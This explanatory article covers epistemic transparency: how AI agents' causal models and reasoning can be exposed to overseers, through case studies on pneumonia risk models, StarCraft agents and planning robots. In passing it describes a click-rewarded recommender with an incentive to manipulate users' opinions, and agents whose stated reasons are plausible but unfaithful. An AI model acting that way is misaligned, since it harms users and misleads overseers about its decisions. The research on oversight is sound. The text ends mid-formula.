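# Epistemic transparency in AI systems: showing an agent's causal model to the people who oversee it

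## What it means to expose an agent's causal model

Epistemic transparency is the degree to which the people overseeing an AI agent can understand the causal model and the reasoning that produce its decisions. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to pursue an objective, such as admitting patients to a hospital or recommending posts to a reader. To choose well, it needs a way to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, which researchers call a world model. The overseer is whoever has to judge, correct or stop the agent, and may be a person or a tool acting for one. Advocates of epistemic transparency want developers to make the agent's model of causes and effects explicit, so that the overseer can inspect, question and correct it before relying on the agent. The mathematics behind the idea comes from the study of causation, and much of its vocabulary comes from a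 debate among philosophers about computer simulations.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a group of research institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, et al., 2015) describes the results. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) A third method, less accurate than the neural networks, produced readable logical rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

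Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger to someone with pneumonia. In a talk for the AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalled that when the team asked doctors about the rule, the doctors concluded that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

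Some invented figures illustrate the mistake. Suppose that 95% of asthmatic pneumonia patients go to intensive care, where 4% of them die, and that the other 5% stay at home, where 20% die. Out of 1,000 such patients, 38 of the 950 in intensive care and 10 of the 50 at home die, a total of 48, or 4.8%. Suppose also that 10% of all other pneumonia patients die. Anyone who looks only at asthma and death will correctly find that asthmatics die about half as often. A hospital that used this finding to decide whom to send home would start with the asthmatics, and 200 of every 1,000 would die instead of 48.

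Testing would not catch the error, because the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients and doctors treated them in the same way. A model that predicts 4.8% is therefore right about them, and one that predicted 20% would score worse. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that such patterns give a model high accuracy on the test set, and adds that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, whereas the hospital would use the predictions to change that care.

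The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. It knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthmatics, but it worried that the networks might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody could see. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home too. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. It scored slightly better than every other method they tried on that data, with an AUC of 0.857, and it contained the same asthma pattern. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

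Their model was readable but not causal, and they warn against interpreting it as causal. Its graphs show only associations. Doctors had to supply the explanation, intensive care, from their own knowledge of how hospitals worked. If someone had drawn a causal diagram, with one arrow from asthma to intensive care and another from intensive care to survival, an overseer without that knowledge could have seen that the low death rate depended on the treatment the hospital was proposing to withdraw.

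### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal model is a set of variables, with arrows for what influences what and a rule giving each variable's value from its causes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take their formal version from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable inside the model has a function, whose inputs are the variable's direct causes and a random term standing for whatever the model leaves out. The random terms are independent of one another, and the arrows never form a loop. For the pneumonia patients, write A for asthma, C for the place of care and Y for death:

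C = f_C(A, ε_C)
Y = f_Y(A, C, ε_Y)

To observe a variable is to pick out the cases in which it happens to have some value. To intervene is to set it from outside, written do(X = x). In the mathematics, an intervention deletes the variable's own function and puts a constant in its place. The arrows into the variable disappear and the other functions stay as they were. With the invented figures:

P(Y = death | A = asthma) = 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 4.8%
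P(Y = death | A = asthma, do(C = home)) = 20%

The second line rests on the assumption that the few asthmatics at home were no different from those in intensive care. If doctors had kept only the mildest cases at home, 20% would be the death rate for mild cases, and sending everybody home would kill more than one in five. Severity would then affect both the place of care and the outcome, so the death rate observed among patients at home would no longer equal the rate under do(home). A diagram at least lets a doctor see that severity is missing and object, which an overseer has no way to do from a list of correlations.

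A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different. Suppose an asthmatic patient went to intensive care and survived. The death rates in intensive care and at home are not enough to determine the probability that she would have died at home. If intensive care never kills anyone who would have lived at home, then it saves 16 in every 100 patients. Since 96 in 100 survive there, the probability that she would have died at home is 16/96, or about 17%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 17% to 21%. The functions and random terms of a full causal model would determine the exact figure, so counterfactuals require a more detailed model than interventions do.

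A causal influence diagram adds a decision-maker, which the example has lacked so far. Everitt and colleagues sort the diagram's nodes into decisions, utilities (the quantities the agent tries to maximize) and ordinary variables. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it chooses. For an agent in charge of admissions, the decision would be "admit or send home". Arrows would run from asthma to the decision and to death, from the decision to death and to cost, and from death and cost to the utility. Whatever rule the agent adopts replaces the link between asthma and intensive care that the doctors' habits had created. A pattern that held only because of those habits is therefore no guide to the effects of the agent's own choices.

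Diagrams of this kind can also reveal problems with an objective. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Because a path runs from the decision through the user's opinions to the reward, the system may have an incentive to change those opinions, for instance by showing polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. The designers can see this before they build anything. But they are relying on their own drawing of the situation and a theorem about what an ideal agent would do in it, neither of which shows whether a trained network holds anything like the same structure.

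### What "transparency" means here

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the best-known definition of epistemic opacity in this debate. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque to them if, given their nature, they could never know all of those elements. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, which perform too many calculations too quickly for any group of people to reproduce.

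The definition makes opacity depend on who is looking, which seems right, but it is less clear about what that person has to know. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, illustrates the problem with a dilemma about how to divide a simulation into steps. If the steps are few and large, a scientist may well know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If each step is a single addition, it is doubtful that every step is relevant. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This notion is more useful for oversight, since no overseer will check every multiplication in a neural network, and few would learn much by doing so.

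Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, instead distinguishes kinds of transparency by what is known. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. For example, someone with the weights and input of a small neural network can trace every artificial neuron's response without knowing why the network classified an image correctly. In the pneumonia case, reading the asthma rule gave the researchers some functional transparency, but to see why the rule was dangerous they had to know how the data had come about, which Creel counts under run transparency.

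*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) gives the account of transparency closest to this subject. It defines an AI system as transparent to a person to the extent that the person is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On this view, one thing causally explains another if changing the first while holding other causes fixed goes along with a change in the second. For example, an applicant's references explain a rejection if better references would have got them the job. The applicant need not know how the system encodes references, just as someone can understand a volume knob without understanding the amplifier. Transparency in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the person as well as the system, so a diagram that makes an agent transparent to its engineers may leave it opaque to a ward nurse. More detail can reduce transparency, because an explanation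 that includes too much is confusing.

Vaassen is chiefly concerned with people affected by decisions, who need to know what they could change. An overseer also needs to know what the agent believes about the causes of the outcomes at stake. "The system sent you home because you have asthma" could correctly explain why the agent made a disastrous decision without showing what the agent takes to be the causes of death. Epistemic transparency, as defined at the outset, covers both the causes of the agent's choice and the agent's own causal beliefs.

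The term "transparency" has no settled meaning. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, list seven definitions from different fields, including disclosing privacy policies and publishing enough detail to reproduce a result. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that some writers treat transparency as a property of AI systems, while others treat it as the situation of the people trying to understand them. A developer who promises a transparent agent may mean almost any of these.

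### The model, the objective and the account

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as something that acts on its environment to achieve goals, based on its beliefs about that environment. Either the beliefs or the goals can be wrong without the other. An admissions agent built on the asthma rule would have a decent objective but false beliefs about what keeps patients alive. The recommender may have very accurate beliefs about its users, and the more accurate they are, the more effectively it can manipulate them. Exposing an agent's world model therefore does not expose its objective, so an overseer who checks only the world model can miss a bad objective.

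Many systems also produce an account of their own reasoning. The most familiar is a language model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. Such an account is faithful if it matches the process that produced the decision. A faithful account can still describe a bad process. The asthma rule stated exactly how the rule-based system assessed patients, and it was dangerous. An account can also be plausible without being faithful. Suppose an admissions agent sends a 30-year-old asthmatic home and gives her youth as the reason. An overseer can change only her age in the record, to 80, and run the agent again, then restore her age, delete the asthma and rerun it. If the decision changes when the asthma is deleted but not when the age is changed, the account was unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible. This test is itself an intervention, and it can miss causes. If two reasons were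 each enough to produce the decision, removing either one alone changes nothing, and an overseer can only vary the factors they think of.

Some explanations come from outside the system. LIME, a widely used tool that Creel discusses, runs a classifier on cases similar to the one being explained and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. If a medical system weighs thousands of tiny factors, LIME gives the doctor a short list of reasons, though the system never contained reasons in that form. The list may predict the system's behaviour well for cases similar to that patient's. Mei and colleagues accept that explanations based on correlation can help experts find bugs, but doubt that they are honest towards ordinary users, because a company could use them to win trust that its system does not deserve.

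### What the overseer has to be able to do

Overseers need to understand an agent so that they can predict what it will do, especially in conditions that the tests did not cover. They also need that understanding to detect errors, correct them, and stop the agent when correction fails or comes too late. The pneumonia researchers managed most of this with their readable models. They found the asthma term and could delete it or redraw it by hand, and they withheld the networks they could not read. Correcting the error was harder, though. With the invented figures, deleting the asthma term would leave an asthmatic at roughly the average risk, near 10%, when the risk at home is 20%. To correct the model properly, the researchers would need the risk under do(home), and only 5% of the asthmatic patients in the records provide any information about it.

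*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires similar abilities for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and halt it, while remaining aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. These duties were postponed in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

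The article mentions interpretation tools but does not require a causal model. Whether causal models would give overseers these abilities is an open, largely empirical issue. The answer depends on four questions, which apply to any system or method meant to expose an agent's reasoning.

1. Is there a model to expose? An agent may have a written causal graph, or a world model spread through millions of numbers, or perhaps only a set of habits that work in familiar conditions.
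2. Is what the overseer sees faithful? A tidy graph beside the agent is of little use if something else drives the behaviour.
3. Can the overseer understand it? A faithful model may have too many variables for anyone to follow, or may use concepts that no human has.
4. Does oversight improve? People with an explanation in front of them might catch more of the agent's mistakes, or they might simply trust it more, including when it is wrong.

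## A StarCraft II agent that explains its actions with a causal graph

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build a base and raise an army to destroy their opponent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play a simplified version and built a program that explains why the agent took one action and why it didn't take another. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually adjusting its policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) to collect more reward. Its training was "model-free", meaning that it never learned an explicit model of how its moves affect the game, so the researchers had to supply a causal model themselves.

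### A graph whose arrows carry actions

They call their graph an action influence model. It resembles the causal model of the pneumonia patients, except that each arrow applies only when the agent takes a particular action. The StarCraft graph has four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train a fighting unit, and attack. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) lists its nine variables: the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and fighting units the agent has; the health and location of those fighting units; the enemy's location; and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The last two variables represent the reward, and every path of arrows ends at one of them.

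An ordinary causal model has one function for each variable. An action influence model has one for each action that can change the variable. With W for workers, S for supply depots, B for barracks and U for fighting units, two of the functions are:

S = f_S,build depot(W)
U = f_U,train unit(S, B)

The researchers drew the arrows by hand and estimated the functions from data. As the agent trained, they recorded the situation, action, reward and next situation at each step. They then fitted the functions to these records by regression, using each record to update only the functions attached to the action taken. They argue that learning a full model of the game is hard, whereas people can easily state which way the arrows point and check their answer against data. The functions need only be accurate enough to explain particular moves.

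### From a question to an answer

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why. The program starts at the variable which that action changes and follows the arrows to the reward:

supply depots → fighting units → enemy units and buildings destroyed

Depots allow the agent to support a larger army, and the army destroys the enemy. When a path through the graph is long, the program reports only the beginning and end, since the whole path might overwhelm the user. The program has no information about what the user already knows, so it gives everyone the same answer.

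"Why not?" questions take more work to answer. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 fighting units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it didn't build a barracks.

1. The program finds the path for the actual action, as above.
2. It finds the path for the alternative, which runs from barracks to fighting units to enemy losses.
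3. It uses the fitted functions to work out a counterfactual state, in which building a barracks would have been the best choice according to the model. That state has 3 supply depots, and the other values are the same.
4. It compares the two states and keeps only what differs, which is 1 depot against 3.
5. It puts the result into a sentence template. The agent prefers to build a supply depot in order to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

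A user who asks "why not a barracks?" might want to know what would have happened if the agent had built one. The example doesn't show this, because the army and the enemy's losses are identical in both states. The user learns only that the agent has too few depots, and the finished sentence leaves out the figure of 3.

### The study of 120 people

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon's crowd-working site and divided them evenly into four groups. One group only watched videos of the agent playing. Another also received explanations from an older method, which names a variable that the action is likely to increase. A third received causal explanations, and the last received more detailed causal explanations from a graph with smaller actions added.

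After learning to recognise the agent's actions, participants watched five 15-second clips. In the groups with explanations, they could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action and saw a written answer beside the relevant part of the graph. They rated the explanations after each clip. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next in each. Half of these tasks involved a chain of causes they had already seen, and half required them to combine chains. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire about trust.

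A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

| Condition | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant-variable explanations | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

Participants scored significantly higher with causal explanations than with video alone (p = 0.006) or the older method (p = 0.034). When "I don't know" earned no points, they averaged about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with causal explanations and 4.2 with video alone. Scores with the detailed version didn't differ significantly from those in any other condition.

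Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the older method's. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly, and neither did their ratings of how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed or how confident they felt in it, the study's four measures of trust. The researchers suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. Similar trust ratings aren't in themselves a failure for oversight. Everyone watched the same agent, so the study couldn't show whether people trusted a good agent more than a bad one.

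Predicting an agent's next move is also only part of understanding it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal from an explanation. People who were told the agent's next action chose the right goal 28.7% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best of the four types of explanation, a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, raised this to 53.0%. People's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. The study did not test causal graphs, but its results are a reason to give the StarCraft study's prediction scores more weight than its satisfaction ratings, and to be careful about treating even the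 prediction scores as a measure of understanding.

### A sensible move or the agent's reason?

The policy that picks the StarCraft agent's moves does not use the causal graph. Deleting the graph would not change how the agent plays, and redrawing an arrow would change only the explanations.

Suppose the agent's policy were to build a depot every two minutes, regardless of what was happening in the game. If a user asked why it built one, the program would still answer that depots lead to a bigger army, which leads to more destruction. It derives that answer from the action, the graph and the state of the game, without using the policy. The answer would correctly describe how StarCraft works but give the wrong reason for the agent's action.

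Madumal and colleagues tested whether their functions could predict the agent's behaviour. For each action, they calculated how much it would change the variable it affects, and they predicted that the agent would take the action with the largest effect. The predictions were correct up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but only about 57% of the time in a task where a simulated robot learns to walk, which involves continuous movements that the method handles badly. The procedure assumes that the agent is trying to play optimally, so a high score shows that the agent usually acts as a good player would, but not how it chooses its moves.

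The human results have the same limitation. A well-trained agent mostly makes sensible moves, so anyone who understands the game better will predict its moves better. Overseers most need an explanation when the agent is about to do something that isn't sensible, which is when a model of the game is least likely to help them.

The team acknowledged the problem in a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Because the functions describe the environment rather than the policy, they show why a move makes sense but not why the agent made it. The team therefore trained a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree predicts the agent's action from the state of the game through a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent has more than two barracks. It predicted the agent's actions better than the functions did in all six test environments.

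| Environment | Causal functions (best of three versions) | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree is at least a model of the agent, but it is still a second system that imitates the first, and in LunarLander it gets more than a quarter of the actions wrong. Combining it with the graph creates another problem, because the method removes any variable from the tree's reasons that isn't on the hand-drawn causal path, treating it as causally irrelevant. In one example, the tree's reasons for building a depot are that the agent has 4 fighting units and 1 barracks, and the filter keeps only the number of units. If an agent based its decisions on something irrelevant, like the clock in the two-minute habit, the filter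 would remove the evidence of this from the explanation.

The follow-up's other addition came from studying how people explain the agent's actions. Thirty participants wrote 240 explanations, often mentioning a later action that the current one would make possible. For example, the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the later, or "distal", action and added it to the explanation. The user still hears that the agent is training marines to have a larger army, but now also hears that this will enable it to attack.

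Ninety people tried the new explanations in three scenarios: a battle, a rescue, and a building task in which the participant had to help the agent. In the building task, they chose correctly 81% of the time with distal explanations, 50% with the original causal explanations and 46% with none. Distal explanations also scored higher than causal ones in the battle and the rescue, but not significantly. The original explanations did less well than in the first study. The only evidence that they were better than no explanation came from the battle, where one statistical test gave p = 0.019 and another p = 0.056. The researchers couldn't explain why the building task was different. This may be because the task asked people what they would do next themselves, and an explanation that names the agent's next step comes close to telling them what help it needs.

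### Learning the graph from data

In the follow-up, the researchers still drew their graphs by hand and acknowledged that this might become infeasible in larger domains. Drawing by hand also has a less obvious drawback, which became apparent when Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, used a program to find the arrows. Their program draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first still helps predict the second when all the other inputs are known. They tried it on a StarCraft task in which the agent must produce as many marines as possible in 15 minutes. The graph correctly showed that barracks require a supply depot and that marines come from barracks, but it had no arrow from workers to money.

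Human players know that more workers bring in more money, so they would have included an arrow from workers to money if they had drawn the graph by hand. The learned graph lacked that arrow, and Yu and colleagues concluded that the agent had not built enough workers during training to reveal the connection. A hand-drawn graph would have hidden this gap in the agent's experience.

In this task, they also had the agent practise on games simulated by the same causal model that produced the explanations, so a missing arrow in the model could affect how the agent learned to play. They argue that this makes the explanations more faithful. It does improve on a graph that has no influence on the agent, but the policy is still a separate component, and a model that shaped the policy's training may not describe how the policy picks each move. Using fewer arrows also makes the graph easier to read but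 its predictions less accurate.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) applied the most recent version of the approach, *CausalXRL*, to MicroRTS, a small two-team strategy game used for research. They object that attaching arrows to actions tells people little in games with many units. An attacking unit can only attack, so an arrow from attackers to the enemy's base is always present. Their arrows instead connect quantities that experts consider important, mainly the number of each type of unit on each side.

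Experts choose the graph's variables, and the researchers infer the arrows from recordings of trained agents playing many games. For each pair of variables, they fit a statistical model that uses the current value of one to predict how the other will change, with the remaining variables held fixed. They draw an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimated effects are all positive or all negative. On a simplified MicroRTS with 14 variables, the method took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two standard methods. The researchers have to assume that the experts left out no important variable, because an omitted one could produce a false arrow, just as the severity of a patient's illness could distort the pneumonia figures.

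These arrows make up a global graph, which summarises all the recorded games. CausalXRL also draws a local graph for a single moment, in which each arrow has a sign and a strength. In one position, red is building heavy units, and the local graph shows that blue could reduce their number with either ranged or heavy units. The arrow from blue's ranged units is stronger (−0.88, against −0.55 for its heavy units), which suggests that blue should build a barracks and then ranged units. In the game that followed, a blue ranged unit destroyed a red heavy one.

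Eight experienced players of strategy games rated both kinds of graph from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Global graph | Local graph |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Satisfying | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Contained enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |

The local graphs gained most on sufficiency. This may be because the global graph doesn't show whether an arrow stands for an increase or a decrease, as one expert commented. The experts also predicted what would happen next, answering 8 out of 8 questions correctly with local graphs and 4 out of 8 with earlier game states and a standard measure of each variable's importance. Zhang and colleagues describe this evidence as exploratory, which is fair with so few people and answers.

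Even experts didn't find every graph easy to read. One was puzzled by two negative arrows running in opposite directions between blue's heavy and ranged units, until the experimenter explained that building more of one leaves fewer resources for the other. Such loops are possible because the arrows run from present numbers to later changes. Both arrows disappeared from a global graph when the researchers raised their threshold from 95% to 99%. Raising it from 90% to 95% had already removed the arrow running from red's barracks to its heavy units, even though barracks produce heavy units. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a missing arrow that there is no influence.

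### Checking the explanation against the policy

Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs are surrogates for the agent's behaviour and are not meant to recover its internal reasoning. They report that the local graphs predicted the agent's actions with 86.0% accuracy in the simplified MicroRTS, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. The tree did better in CartPole, a much simpler task, with 94.1% against 91.4%. The graphs in this test included the agent's actions as variables, while the graphs that the experts rated showed numbers of units, so the accuracy figures don't directly measure how faithful the rated graphs were.

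*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns robots that write out their reasoning before they move, distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness by observation. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the stated reasoning produce the action, which only interventions can establish. A causal graph that runs beside the policy cannot be mechanistically faithful, however well it predicts. Researchers continue to build explanations this way. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a causal model learned alongside a policy, whose explanations varied 82% less between similar states than randomly generated ones. Random explanations are a weak baseline, and stability does not show that an explanation is correct.

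Interventions can at least test whether an explanation picks out the factors that matter to the agent's choices. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the features that an explanation marks as critical and see whether the agent's performance drops. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses no surrogate and searches for the smallest change in the situation that would make the agent itself choose differently. For the StarCraft agent, a search like this could establish whether two more supply depots would have led it to build a barracks. The result would be a fact about the policy, though it wouldn't explain why depots affect the agent's choice. The method also needs an environment with discrete variables that it can search.

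Some agents' decision processes can be modelled directly. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) builds a causal graph of the calculation that produces the policy, with the rewards, the probabilities of moving between states and the estimated value of each state as variables. In one example, a robot earns a small reward every time it undergoes repairs. The analysis shows that changing only the reward for one of the robot's destinations would not change its choice, because it plans to keep returning for repairs and will never go there. This reveals a badly designed objective, which a causal graph of the robot's surroundings could easily miss. But the method is exact only for a limited class of planning problems, and it starts from a written-out calculation, which the model-free StarCraft agent does not have.

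## A rescue robot that corrects its supervisor's picture of the task

Unlike the StarCraft agent, a robot that uses a planner has a written model of its task. A planner is a program that searches such a model for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Overseers who want to understand the plan face a different difficulty, because their own model of the task may not match the robot's.

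Researchers at Arizona State University have studied this mostly through the example of search and rescue. A robot explores a building after a disaster while a human supervisor directs it from outside, using the original floor plan. Rubble has blocked some paths, and collapsed walls have opened others. The robot plans around these changes, so the supervisor sees it take a detour for no apparent reason. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) object that earlier programs explained plans in terms of the planner's own model, which is little help to someone with a different one. They propose "model reconciliation", in which the robot works out which differences between its model and the supervisor's make its plan look wrong, and tells the supervisor about those.

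### The planning model

A planning model has four parts. The initial state lists what is true at the start, such as the robot's position and which corridors are clear. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a list of facts that the plan must bring about. Each action also has a cost, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinite if the plan doesn't reach the goal.

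An action's preconditions and effects form a small causal rule about what will happen if the robot takes that action. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. In its model, a tucked arm and a lowered torso are preconditions of moving, and the action "tuck" achieves both. A person who doesn't know this would think the robot is wasting time by folding its arm.

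The planner computes the plan from this model, so the model determines the agent's behaviour, unlike the StarCraft graph. For example, deleting the rubble from a rescue robot's model could send the robot down a blocked corridor.

Write M_R for the robot's model, M_H for what the supervisor takes that model to be, C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot's plan is the best one in its own model:

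C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R)

The supervisor can see something cheaper, or thinks that π won't work at all. The problem is to find the smallest set of corrections E such that

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

Each correction changes one item in the supervisor's model, M_H, such as a fact about the initial state or a precondition of an action, to match the robot's model, M_R. After the corrections, no plan looks better to the supervisor than the robot's.

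### Three routes through a building

Suppose the robot takes a route of 10 steps, each with a weight of 1. The supervisor's map shows two shorter routes, of 6 and 8 steps. The robot has found rubble on the 6-step route and a locked door on the 8-step route. Its battery is also lower than the supervisor thinks, though it has enough charge for any of the three routes.

| What the robot reports | Best route on the supervisor's corrected map |
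|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 steps |
| Rubble | 8 steps |
| Locked door | 6 steps |
| Battery level | 6 steps |
| Rubble and battery level | 8 steps |
| Locked door and battery level | 6 steps |
| Rubble and locked door | 10 steps |
| All three | 10 steps |

The robot needs to mention both the rubble and the door, but nothing else. It leaves out the battery because the battery doesn't affect which route is best. A supervisor might still want to know about a low battery for other reasons, such as deciding what to ask the robot to do next, but the method doesn't account for those reasons.

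The program finds the set by searching through possible versions of the supervisor's model. It starts from M_H, makes one correction at a time, and runs the planner after each one to check whether the robot's plan is now the best. Because it checks smaller sets before larger ones, the first set that works is the smallest. It can save time by first trying corrections that concern the robot's plan or the plan that currently looks best, so here it would try the correction about the rubble before the one about the battery.

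Even so, 10 differences allow 1,024 combinations, and each check requires solving a planning problem. Chakraborti and colleagues found that on two of four block-stacking problems, the search took about 18 seconds with 3 differences and nearly two hours with 10. How much the search shortens the explanation depends on the task. In another block-stacking test, 2 or 3 corrections out of 10 were enough, but in a delivery task with 5 differences, the program had to report 4 or all 5.

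Hybrid systems present a more basic obstacle. They combine discrete choices with quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that optimal planning for these systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. The paper also questions whether a plan has to be optimal to be explained.

### Longer and shorter explanations

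The shortest sufficient set of corrections is called a minimally complete explanation. A simpler approach is to report every difference, but the list may be very long. Another is to report only differences that concern actions in the robot's plan, but that would fail in the example because the rubble and the door are on routes the robot isn't taking.

A minimally complete explanation may no longer justify the plan once the supervisor learns something else. Suppose someone asks why Fetch tucked in its arm and hears only that it must do so before moving. Later they discover that it must also lower its torso. They don't know that tucking the arm does this too, so they expect a separate action and the plan looks wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that no further correction can overturn. Here, Fetch would have to explain both that moving requires a lowered torso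 and that tucking the arm lowers it. Finding such explanations took between 5 and 18 minutes in block stacking, compared with about 2 minutes at most for minimally complete ones.

A supervisor can also ask a contrastive question, which names an alternative. If the question is "why not the 6-step route?", the robot only needs to mention the rubble, because it only has to show that its plan is at least as good as that route. If the supervisor then asks about the 8-step route, the robot can explain about the door. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, recommend this approach when people have only a few alternatives in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead turns the supervisor's question into a constraint on the planner. The robot would plan again with the 6-step route compulsory and show the result, without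 having to correct the supervisor's model first.

### Students as robots and supervisors

A second paper from the Arizona team, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), reports two studies that tried the method on students, using maps on a screen instead of a real building. In the first study, participants played the robot's role. They saw a plan, the true map and a teammate's faulty map, and marked corrections on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal.

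Each person explained 12 plans. Twelve participants received no further instructions and mostly marked every difference. The researchers asked another 10 to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce such explanations, but may not unless asked to be brief. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some compared the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives.

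In the second study, 27 people played the supervisor. On each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's plan was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could pass without losing points. The researchers also told participants they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, though none of the plans was impossible.

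Most of the people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. This is good evidence that people can use corrections to a simple map, but weaker evidence that doing so improves oversight. The researchers reported no comparison with people who judged the same plans without explanations, and the robot's map was always right. Someone who believed everything the robot reported would therefore have done well, but the same trust could be dangerous if the robot's sensors had failed.

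### Explaining a plan or choosing an expected one

A robot can avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the supervisor already expects. Researchers call this an explicable plan. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) also considers balanced plans, which cost more than the robot's best plan but need less explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues combine the considerations in one formula:

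total cost = α × cost of the plan + β × cost of explaining + γ × remaining surprise

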